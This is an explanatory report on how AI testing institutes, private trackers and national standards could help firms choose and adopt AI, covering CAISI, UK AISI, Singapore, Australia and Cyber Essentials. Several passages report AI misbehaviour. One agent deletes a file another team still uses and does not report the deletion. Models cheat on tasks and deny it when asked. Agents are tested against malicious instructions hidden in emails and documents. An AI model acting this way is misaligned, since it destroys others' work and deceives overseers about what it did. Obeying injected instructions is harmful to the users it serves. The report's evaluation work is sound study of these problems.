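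CAISI weighted the five fields equally, but hardly any firm's work would be divided that way. A tutoring company that needed only school mathematics would find the models nearly equal, while a bank rewriting its old software would find GPT-5.5 far better. Relative cost also depended on the benchmark. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive.

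For many firms, the most relevant part of the GLM-5.2 assessment is about hijacking. CAISI had models work as office agents with simulated emails, calendars and documents, and hid malicious instructions in some of this material. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used a program that kept improving its attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. An insurer whose agent reads emails from customers could reasonably use these results to shortlist models.

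The firm would then have to check how it was getting the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that versions hosted by other companies might give different results, especially on security. The prompt also affects the results. CAISI used one from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A supplier normally writes its own prompts, so its product may do better or worse than the model did in the test.

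CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after Z.ai released the model and four weeks before it released GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the new model's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.3 too. A firm that waits for official results will often be choosing a model that already has a successor. But a firm that has downloaded an open model can keep using the same weights, so an old result stays relevant for longer than it would for a rented model that the developer can change.

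The four model assessments that NIST lists for 2026 are all of Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with some safeguards switched off, so those scores do not quite describe the products customers can buy. The assessments are therefore of little help to a firm choosing between products from OpenAI and Google.

### UK AISI's free tools

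An institute can't test every firm's product, but it can give firms the tools to run their own tests. Inspect, UK AISI's free software, lets a user set up a repeatable test, score the answers and keep a full record. AISI also offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations for Inspect, in areas such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge. The insurer could load 500 of its customers' questions into Inspect, put them to two models, and compare the results.

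Apollo Research, which evaluates models for safety, abandoned its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. These are good signs of the software's quality, although both organisations employ specialists. The insurer has some software engineers who could probably learn to use Inspect, but the clinic has none.

The Engineering Playbook has five parts. "Evaluate" covers the test itself, and "Isolate" covers running it safely. "Connect" manages access to developers' models, controls costs and keeps records for audits. "Run" gives researchers a place to work, and "Scale" is for running the largest open models on supercomputers. The insurer might need "Evaluate" and "Connect". Most adopting firms would much rather get a test result than build a testing operation.

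The software also cannot supply the right answers. Someone who knows insurance has to write down what the chatbot should have told each of the 500 customers, which is likely to take longer than running the test.

### Monitoring after launch

The clinic's tool could pass every test in January and get worse in March, when the supplier changes the model or a new doctor with an unfamiliar accent arrives. In 2025 CAISI held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines what the participants said with a review of 87 papers.

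They divide monitoring into six categories. At the clinic, functionality monitoring might mean counting how many drafts the doctors correct each week, and operational monitoring would cover breakdowns and delays. Human factors monitoring includes checking how the doctors and the tool work together. The remaining categories are security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on people. One clinic can hardly measure the last of these.

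The first and third categories are hard to separate. If the doctors correct fewer drafts in June than in January, the tool may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading the drafts. To find out, the clinic could have a second doctor compare 30 notes a month with recordings of the consultations. But if the tool's error rate doubled from 4% to 8%, the average number of faulty notes in the 30 would rise from about one to about two, and the clinic couldn't tell that increase from chance.

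A supplier that collected such checks from 200 clinics would notice the change in the first month, because the expected number of faulty notes would rise from 240 to 480. Clinics would have to share their results, but Rao and colleagues found that firms share little information about their data and incidents. CAISI's *New Report*, which summarizes the findings, also lists a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. Open questions include how often to monitor and how to reduce the burden on customers.

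AI 800-4 therefore gives the clinic a sensible list of things to monitor but no procedure for monitoring them. It is most useful to people who might write a standard on monitoring, because it describes what practitioners have struggled with.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Private companies also publish test results that a buyer can use. On the day UK AISI announced its Zero Energy results, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety tests that covers 78 models and has results from 17 benchmarks. One of the benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

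Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer's name.

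Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of what agents do at work. Gray Swan repeated the tests, but as with the 100 questions, repetition does not enlarge the sample. The difference between 0.8% and 4.1% might well shrink or vanish with 25 new scenarios. The difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is much too large to disappear that way, and a firm would be unwise to let Gemini 3.8 Flash delete files unsupervised.

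UK AISI's July study of cheating covered five older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and their rates fell in a much narrower range. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高*, reports that the rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. A buyer can't compare the two sets of figures directly, because UK AISI used hacking challenges with strict rules and Gray Swan used everyday work. The July study's warning for any firm with agents is that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

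For an adopting firm, Gray Swan's tracker is in some ways more useful than anything from the US centre. It names American models as well as Chinese ones, includes them soon after release, and covers tasks closer to office work. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test questions private, but this means outsiders can't check whether they are fair. AI developers have also sponsored some of its public hacking competitions. An institute could help buyers at little cost by repeating a few of Gray Swan's tests and publishing whether it got similar results.

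### Singapore's pilot

The Singapore government has gone further than most in testing products for the firms that use them. In February 2025 its digital regulator, IMDA, and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The applications included customer-service chatbots and a tool at Changi General Hospital for summarising medical reports, similar to the one the clinic uses. The organisers published their findings at the end of May.

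The testers examined finished applications, including the prompts, documents and filters around the model. Their first difficulty was deciding what to test. A general list of AI risks was of limited help, because the serious errors in a medical summary, such as a missing allergy, are quite different from those in a travel chatbot, and only people who knew the work could say which errors mattered.

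Suitable test data was also scarce. Firms rarely had realistic cases with correct answers, so the testers and their clients had to create them, including the rare and difficult cases that ordinary records seldom contain. Some pairs could not learn enough from the final answer about why an application had failed, so they had to examine the intermediate steps, such as whether a chatbot had found the right document before replying. Many testers used another AI model to grade the answers, which saved time but required careful instructions and checks by people.

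The pilot had only 17 volunteers and no comparison group, so it can't show how much safer the applications became. It is better evidence about the work involved. An institute's general benchmark would not have solved the first two problems, because both required knowledge of a particular job. An institute could help with the others, and the international network's guidance already covers how to check an AI grader.

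IMDA and the foundation used the lessons in a draft "starter kit" for testing applications, which covered false answers, undesirable content, data leaks and malicious prompts. In July 2025 they followed the pilot with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continued to match firms with testers and extended the work to agents. Singapore's testing institute, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, led neither project.

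## Whether standards make it easier for firms to adopt AI

Singapore's pilot gave each firm a specialist tester, which few small firms could afford on their own. Supporters of shared standards and government testing think the cost of hiring testers keeps many firms from using AI at all. The British government made a similar claim when it founded its institute in 2023, but offered no evidence.

### The cost of checking

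The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a faulty one won't pay the full price of a sound car, so owners of sound cars stop selling and the average quality falls. Similarly, a clinic that can't tell a careful supplier's AI note-taking tool from a careless supplier's may buy the careless supplier's cheap tool or do without.

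A published test could make an AI tool worth adopting by reducing what a firm spends on checking it, but proving compliance with a standard could cost more than the firm would gain. In this invented example, a tool would be worth £30,000 to a firm after paying the supplier, but checking it properly would cost £40,000. The firm would lose £10,000, so it declines. A testing institute then publishes a test of the tool that saves the firm £25,000 of this work. The remaining checks cost £15,000, so the firm would gain £15,000 by adopting. But if the firm's customers also want proof that it follows the institute's standard, and assembling the proof costs £20,000, the firm would lose £5,000 and would decline again.

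The shared test changes the decision only for firms that would gain between £15,000 and £40,000 from the tool. A firm that would gain £60,000 would have adopted it anyway, and one that would gain only £10,000 still wouldn't. If all firms have to prove compliance, the range shrinks to between £35,000 and £40,000.

If 1,000 firms each avoided £25,000 of checking, together they would save £25 million, and the institute might do the work once for a small fraction of that. Each firm would still have to spend the remaining £15,000 on testing the tool on its own cases, which an official test can't cover.

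Certificates seem to have helped sellers in other markets. In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), Ann Terlaak and Andrew King followed American factories for 11 years. Factories grew faster after certification, and the effect was larger where buyers had more trouble getting information about suppliers, as Akerlof's argument would predict. They did not examine whether the factories' customers became more willing to try a new technology.

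### Why firms say they do not use AI

The argument holds only if the need to check AI products is what stops firms from buying them. Several official surveys cover firms' reasons for not using AI, but none directly measures the cost of checking.

DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* is based on 3,500 telephone interviews, conducted between February and May 2025, with British firms that had at least five employees. About 9% of the firms called completed an interview. The survey found that 16% of firms used AI and another 5% planned to.

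In the winter of 2025–26, about 117,000 US businesses, roughly 10% of those asked, answered the Census Bureau's extra questions on AI, and about 18% of firms were using AI (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* (Smith) reports the reasons firms in that state gave for not planning to use AI. North Carolina's rates of AI use are close to the national ones.

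The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries in late 2024 for *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, questioned only firms that had considered AI and decided against it. The Bulgarian chamber of commerce, BCCI, published its figures for 2025.

| Firms that gave reasons | No use for AI, or unsuitable | Skills or knowledge | Cost | Answers closest to safety and trust | Source |
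|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK firms, including AI users | 71% | 60% | 23% | Unclear regulation 28%, ethical concerns 22% | DSIT |
| North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI | 63% | Lack of knowledge 22%, lack of skilled workers 6% | 7% | Privacy or security 22% | Smith |
| Small and medium-sized firms without generative AI | 57% | 50% | Not given | Copyright, legal or regulatory worries 54%, what happens to their data 52% | OECD |
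| EU firms that considered AI but do not use it | 21% in 2024 | 70% | Not given | Unclear legal consequences 54%, data protection 53% | BCCI |

Lack of a use is the most common reason for not adopting AI in every survey except Eurostat's, which asked firms that had considered AI and so had presumably already thought of a use for it. The choice of firms affects the other answers too. Data protection worried 53% of the firms that had considered AI and decided against it, but Euronews (2026) reports that it held back only about 8% of all European businesses.

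DSIT also asked firms how significant each barrier was. Ethical concerns ranked highest, with 80% of the firms that mentioned them calling them significant, but few firms mentioned them. Multiplying the share of firms that mentioned each barrier by the share of those that called it significant gives a different order. Lack of a use was a significant barrier for about 44% of all firms, lack of skills for about 36%, unclear regulation for about 20% and ethical concerns for about 18%.

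These results count against the idea that a lack of trusted tests is the main obstacle, but they don't rule it out. None of the nine barriers on DSIT's list concerned testing, accuracy or trust in a product, so a firm that couldn't judge whether a tool was good enough had to choose another answer, such as skills or cost. One small firm told DSIT that its main challenge was cost, then added, "You don't know if you're buying something fantastic or not." A survey would record that as a cost barrier, even though the firm was also describing the problem Akerlof identified, that buyers lack information about quality.

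DSIT's researchers also asked about trust in 100 longer interviews. Most firms had some worries about accuracy or data security but said these had not prevented or delayed their use of AI. However, a transport company had tried cameras meant to detect people and moving objects near its lorries, found them unreliable and did not install them more widely. Another firm was waiting for a product to become reliable enough to justify its price. An independent test might have saved both firms some time, but if the products were as poor as they thought, it would have given them stronger grounds for rejecting them.

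Some firms wanted an official list of approved tools. Britain tried something similar for ordinary business software with its Help to Grow: Digital scheme, which opened in January 2022 and offered small firms 50% off products from an approved list, up to £5,000. It was supposed to reach 100,000 firms, but so few used it that the government closed it after about a year. The scheme covered only a few types of software and excluded many firms that already had them, so it isn't a close test of an approved list for AI. Still, if so few firms used an official list that came with a discount, a list alone may not attract many.

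### Large firms, small firms and firms that are nearly ready

Both AI use and the barriers to it vary with firm size. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found in June 2026 that 28% of firms with fewer than ten employees used AI, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. Among firms with at least ten employees, 41% reported no barriers in the previous three months. A lack of expertise had prevented or delayed AI use at around 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees. Cost had done the same at 7% to 14% of firms, depending on size. Fewer firms mentioned regulation or their employees' concerns.

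The smallest firms are more likely than larger ones to see no use for AI, according to a 2026 European Central Bank survey of the euro area. A large company usually has at least one office where AI could help, but it also has more to check. In DSIT's survey, 39% of large firms using AI said unclear regulation had held back wider use, compared with 26% of all firms using AI. In the interviews, large firms worried most about data security and smaller ones about accuracy.

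A standard is most likely to affect firms that already want AI but have not yet chosen a product. DSIT found that 43% of firms planning to adopt AI mentioned unclear regulation, compared with 28% of all firms. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey of American small businesses, 54% of those planning to use AI within a year had trouble finding tools that met their needs, according to America's SBDC, a network of advice centres. Among firms already using AI, accuracy was the most common challenge, at 46%. Published tests could help with both problems.

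But these firms are a small minority, and many others have adopted AI without waiting for a standard. Among British firms with at least ten employees, the ONS found that the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Hardly any of the firms using AI could have looked up an official test of the product they were buying.

Many firms probably did little formal checking of their own. Among firms in DSIT's survey that used or planned to use AI and could estimate their spending, the median spend in 2024 was £2,000, and 27% of firms using AI had spent nothing. A firm using a free chatbot is unlikely to pay £40,000 to have it checked. Its staff read and correct the answers instead, and 84% of firms using AI said people gave its output at least some input or checking. For these firms, a standard might help them choose a product or use it better, but it wouldn't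 be the reason they adopted AI.

The effort of checking probably matters more for riskier uses. The same survey found that 32% of firms using or planning to use agents faced significant barriers, compared with 18% for text generation. An employee can read a draft email before sending it, but agents are meant to work without someone approving each step. The ONS found that only 10% of AI-using firms with ten or more employees used AI extensively. If standards help, they may have more effect on what firms let AI do than on how many firms use it.

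### The American sector projects

The US centre has made adoption a large part of its work. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the American economy first among the centre's areas of focus. In May, Stevie Bergman, the centre's head of applied systems, said that firms needed help understanding which system "is best for my use cases", according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026).

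The centre began by asking organisations what was stopping them from adopting AI. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* invited hospitals, financial firms, schools and others in their sectors to online workshops in April 2026. Applicants had to send up to a page on the barriers they faced with one or more common uses of AI. NIST wanted examples of success and failure, and especially wanted to hear from people who buy, test and install AI systems.

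Starting with workshops was sensible, because a hospital and a bank may need quite different tests. The centre planned to turn the answers into a roadmap of evaluation projects that would lower barriers to adoption, and to publish the barriers that other agencies would have to deal with. If hospitals said they couldn't compare note-taking tools, for example, the centre could develop a test for them. If they said patients' records were in formats the tools couldn't read, another agency might be better placed to help. But participants had chosen to apply, and firms that see no use for AI were unlikely to do so. The centre could therefore learn why interested organisations struggle to adopt AI, but not how common each problem is.

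In April, the US Treasury (2026) reported on a roundtable where participants said that smaller financial firms were short of data and money for AI. Some proposed a shared "sandbox" in which firms could pool data and test tools under simulated market conditions. This would spread the costs among firms, and a small bank could test a fraud detector on far more cases of fraud than it sees in a year.

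NIST was also designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity to raise adoption and productivity. By late November, NIST's news list for the centre included no results from the sector workshops.

### Evaluating AI for federal agencies

The centre's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) concerns one very large buyer, the federal government. The GSA describes USAi as a platform where federal employees can try AI models from several companies before their agency decides what to buy. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre will help develop ways to test AI's performance, security and functionality in employees' real work. The two bodies also plan guidelines for assessing AI before agencies use it and tools for measuring how well it works afterwards.

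Suppose 20 agencies each want an AI system to summarise letters from the public. Each might spend two months designing its own test unless they had a shared method, which would let them use the same basic test and add some of their own letters. A supplier would then need to answer only one set of technical questions instead of 20.

The GSA says the goal is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. It could measure part of this fairly easily by recording how long agencies take to approve a system, how many systems they reject, and how often they later withdraw one. Neither body has published such figures. Even good results would apply only loosely to small firms, because federal agencies have procurement staff and security specialists and are under political pressure to use AI.

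No testing institute appears to have published a measurement of whether its tests or guidance led firms to adopt AI. The British government's 2023 prediction is still untested.

### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia went further than Britain or the United States in writing a standard for firms that use AI. In September 2024 its industry department published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, developed with the National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI. The first version was mainly for organisations that use AI systems, with more advice for developers to follow. It had ten guardrails, which told organisations to:

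1. make someone accountable, and plan how to comply with the law;
2. set up a process to identify and reduce risks;
3. protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of data;
4. test systems before use and monitor them afterwards;
5. keep meaningful human control;
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI, its decisions or its output;
7. let people affected by a system challenge its use or results;
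8. share information with other firms in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders could use to check compliance;
10. consult the people affected, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

The standard also gave advice on buying AI. This could help a firm like the insurer, before it signs a contract, to ask its supplier for the information that many of the guardrails require.

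The government had reason to think firms needed help. When it launched the standard, it cited a survey in which 78% of Australian businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29% were following the practices the researchers looked for. If anything, many of these businesses were overconfident about adopting AI, and a good standard might have made some of them slow down.

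On the same day, the government also proposed compulsory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. The first nine were almost the same as those in the voluntary standard, while the tenth would have required a formal assessment of compliance. Firms could therefore use the voluntary standard to prepare for a possible law, which gave them a reason to do the work early.

In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the standard with its shorter *Guidance for AI Adoption*. The guidance has six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. It comes in a basic version for firms starting out and a more detailed one for technical and governance specialists. The centre also supplied templates, including ones for a company AI policy and a register of AI systems.

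The centre presented the guidance as an update that simplified the advice and extended it to developers. A small business owner is more likely to read six practices than ten guardrails and their many sub-requirements, and a template can save hours of work. The change of title, from "safety standard" to "guidance for adoption", also fitted a change in policy. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended pausing the plan for compulsory guardrails. In December the government dropped the compulsory guardrails in its National AI Plan and chose to rely mainly on existing laws, so firms no longer had a coming AI law to prepare for.

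It's hard to tell whether either document affected adoption. In the National AI Centre's regular survey of small and medium-sized businesses, AI use was about 35% to 40% in the months around the standard's publication, with no clear jump. Even a jump would have been hard to attribute to the standard, because AI products were improving quickly and use was rising in countries without such a standard. The government did not publish a comparison between firms that followed the standard and similar firms that didn't, and it replaced the standard after 13 months, too soon to learn much about its long-term effects.

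The Australian case was also not a test of standards led by an institute, because the government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, a month after the new guidance came out. The institute was given A$29.9 million and was due to start work in early 2026. Its job is to test and monitor advanced AI, advise ministers and regulators, and work with institutes abroad, while the National AI Centre remains responsible for helping businesses. This division of work is reasonable, but somebody has to turn the institute's results into advice that a shop or a dental practice can use.

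### Cyber Essentials

The closest comparison with data on outcomes is Cyber Essentials, a computer security scheme that the British government launched in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. Its five groups of technical controls cover firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, access limits, and protection against malicious software. The National Cyber Security Centre is responsible for the technical content, and private certifiers check the applicants. An institute-led AI standard for ordinary firms might work in roughly the same way.

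To get the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm completes a questionnaire, which a certifier reviews. In 2025 the certificate cost about £320 plus tax for the smallest firms and £600 for the largest. Cyber Essentials Plus, the higher level, adds a hands-on technical test and costs more. Certificates last a year. A British organisation with turnover below £20 million that certifies all its systems gets some cyber insurance at no extra charge. Since 2014 the government has required the certificate for some of its contracts.

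Few businesses have adopted Cyber Essentials despite its low price. In the government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, about 3% of businesses said they followed it, and only 12% had heard of it. The fee is only part of the cost, since a firm may also have to replace old computers or pay someone to change its settings. But the figures suggest that a cheap, well-designed standard can exist for more than a decade without reaching most small firms.

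The government's 2024 evaluation of the scheme reported that organisations with the controls in place made 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. But some of the difference may be due to the kind of firm that seeks a certificate. Suppose certification has no effect, and careful firms have a 1% chance of a claim each year while careless ones have a 10% chance. If every certified firm is careful and 80% of the others are careless, the claim rates will be 1% for certified firms and 8.2% for the rest, so certified firms will make 88% fewer claims.

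Other evidence suggests that the controls do have an effect. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), a Lancaster University study, examined whether the controls would protect typical small-business networks against 200 known vulnerabilities. It found that they would fully or partly deal with nearly all of the vulnerabilities. The study avoids the selection problem because it assessed the controls directly, but its result depends on firms applying them properly.

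The wealth manager St James's Place required the businesses in its network of more than 2,000 advisers to get Cyber Essentials Plus. It then reported about 80% fewer security incidents. Careless advisers had to take part too, so selection bias is much less of a problem than in the insurance figures. However, the company had no comparison group, and other changes over the same period may have contributed.

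This is fairly good evidence that a short list of specific controls can make firms safer. It is less useful as evidence about adoption, because nearly every firm already used computers and the internet when the scheme began, so the certificate couldn't persuade many of them to start. The controls are also easier to specify than good AI practice. A certifier can check whether a firm installs urgent software updates within 14 days, but there is no equally simple rule for whether a medical summary is accurate enough.

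### The burden on small firms

Proving compliance costs a small firm more relative to its size, because much of the work is the same for every firm. A firm with annual sales of £1 million that spends £20,000 on policies, records and an audit is spending 2% of its sales. For a firm with sales of £1 billion, the same bill would be 0.002%. The larger firm will probably have more systems to document, but not 1,000 times as many, and it already employs people who know how to deal with auditors.

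A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated what the EU's proposed AI rules would cost suppliers. A company with no quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Companies that already had such a system would pay much less, which suggests the advantage an established supplier has over a new one. The estimate was for suppliers of high-risk systems under a binding law, so it is far above what a clinic would spend to follow voluntary guidance.

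Experience with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, suggests that this advantage can affect a market. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside suppliers that websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Soon after the law took effect in 2018, websites were using about 15% fewer of them, and smaller suppliers had lost the most business. Website owners may have felt safer with large suppliers that could show they complied. If AI buyers reacted to a demanding standard in the same way, a small company with a better product could lose sales to a large one that had better evidence of compliance.

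A small firm may have to follow even a voluntary standard if a large customer requires it. But a common standard could save the firm money if it replaces the different questionnaires its customers use. For example, if five questionnaires each take £5,000 of staff time and one £10,000 certificate replaces them all, the firm saves £15,000. If the customers want the certificate as well as their own questionnaires, the firm pays £10,000 more.

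The cost of meeting a standard also depends on who has to provide the evidence. If the supplier of the note-taking tool spends £20,000 on an independent test and shares the results with 200 clinics, the cost is £100 per clinic. If each clinic has to produce its own £20,000 file, the total is £4 million, and most of the files will repeat the same facts. A standard for small firms should therefore put most of the technical work on suppliers and leave each firm a short list of tasks only it can do, such as training its staff and checking a sample of results. Australia's basic version moved in this direction by giving beginners less to do, though a template doesn't oblige suppliers to answer a firm's questions.

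### A trial that could settle the question

A government could test whether standards increase adoption with a randomised trial. It might recruit small firms considering AI for a particular task, such as answering customers' emails, and divide them into three groups. One group would get ordinary public advice. Another would also get an institute's test results for the main products, in plain language, with separate scores for easy and hard cases. Firms in the third group would get the same results and have to document that they followed a short standard, as a large customer might require.

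After a year, researchers would record how many firms in each group were using AI for the task, how much time and money they spent on checking, and how many mistakes the AI made in a sample of real emails. Mistakes matter because a standard that persuaded firms to adopt bad products would be a failure. Comparing the groups would also show whether the cost of documentation cancelled out the benefit of the test results, as it does in the invented example.

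The trial would need about 960 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in AI adoption from 30% with ordinary advice to 36% with test results. Only 5% of the firms in DSIT's survey were planning to adopt AI, so finding nearly 2,900 of them through random telephone calls would be expensive. Trade associations, banks and accountants could probably recruit them more cheaply, though the results would then apply mainly to firms with such contacts.

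Keeping test results from the firms in the first group would be awkward, especially if a product turned out to be dangerous. An institute could instead choose 20 types of product, such as booking agents and medical note-takers, and randomly pick ten to test first. It would publish every result as soon as it was ready and compare adoption of the two sets of products during the first year. With only 20 types, the comparison could miss a small effect, but the institute would have to do the tests anyway.

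Either trial could include another group that received a few days of training costing as much as the test results. Firms mention a lack of skills far more often than anything like a lack of tests. If the training raised adoption more than the test results did, it would be a better use of public money for increasing adoption.
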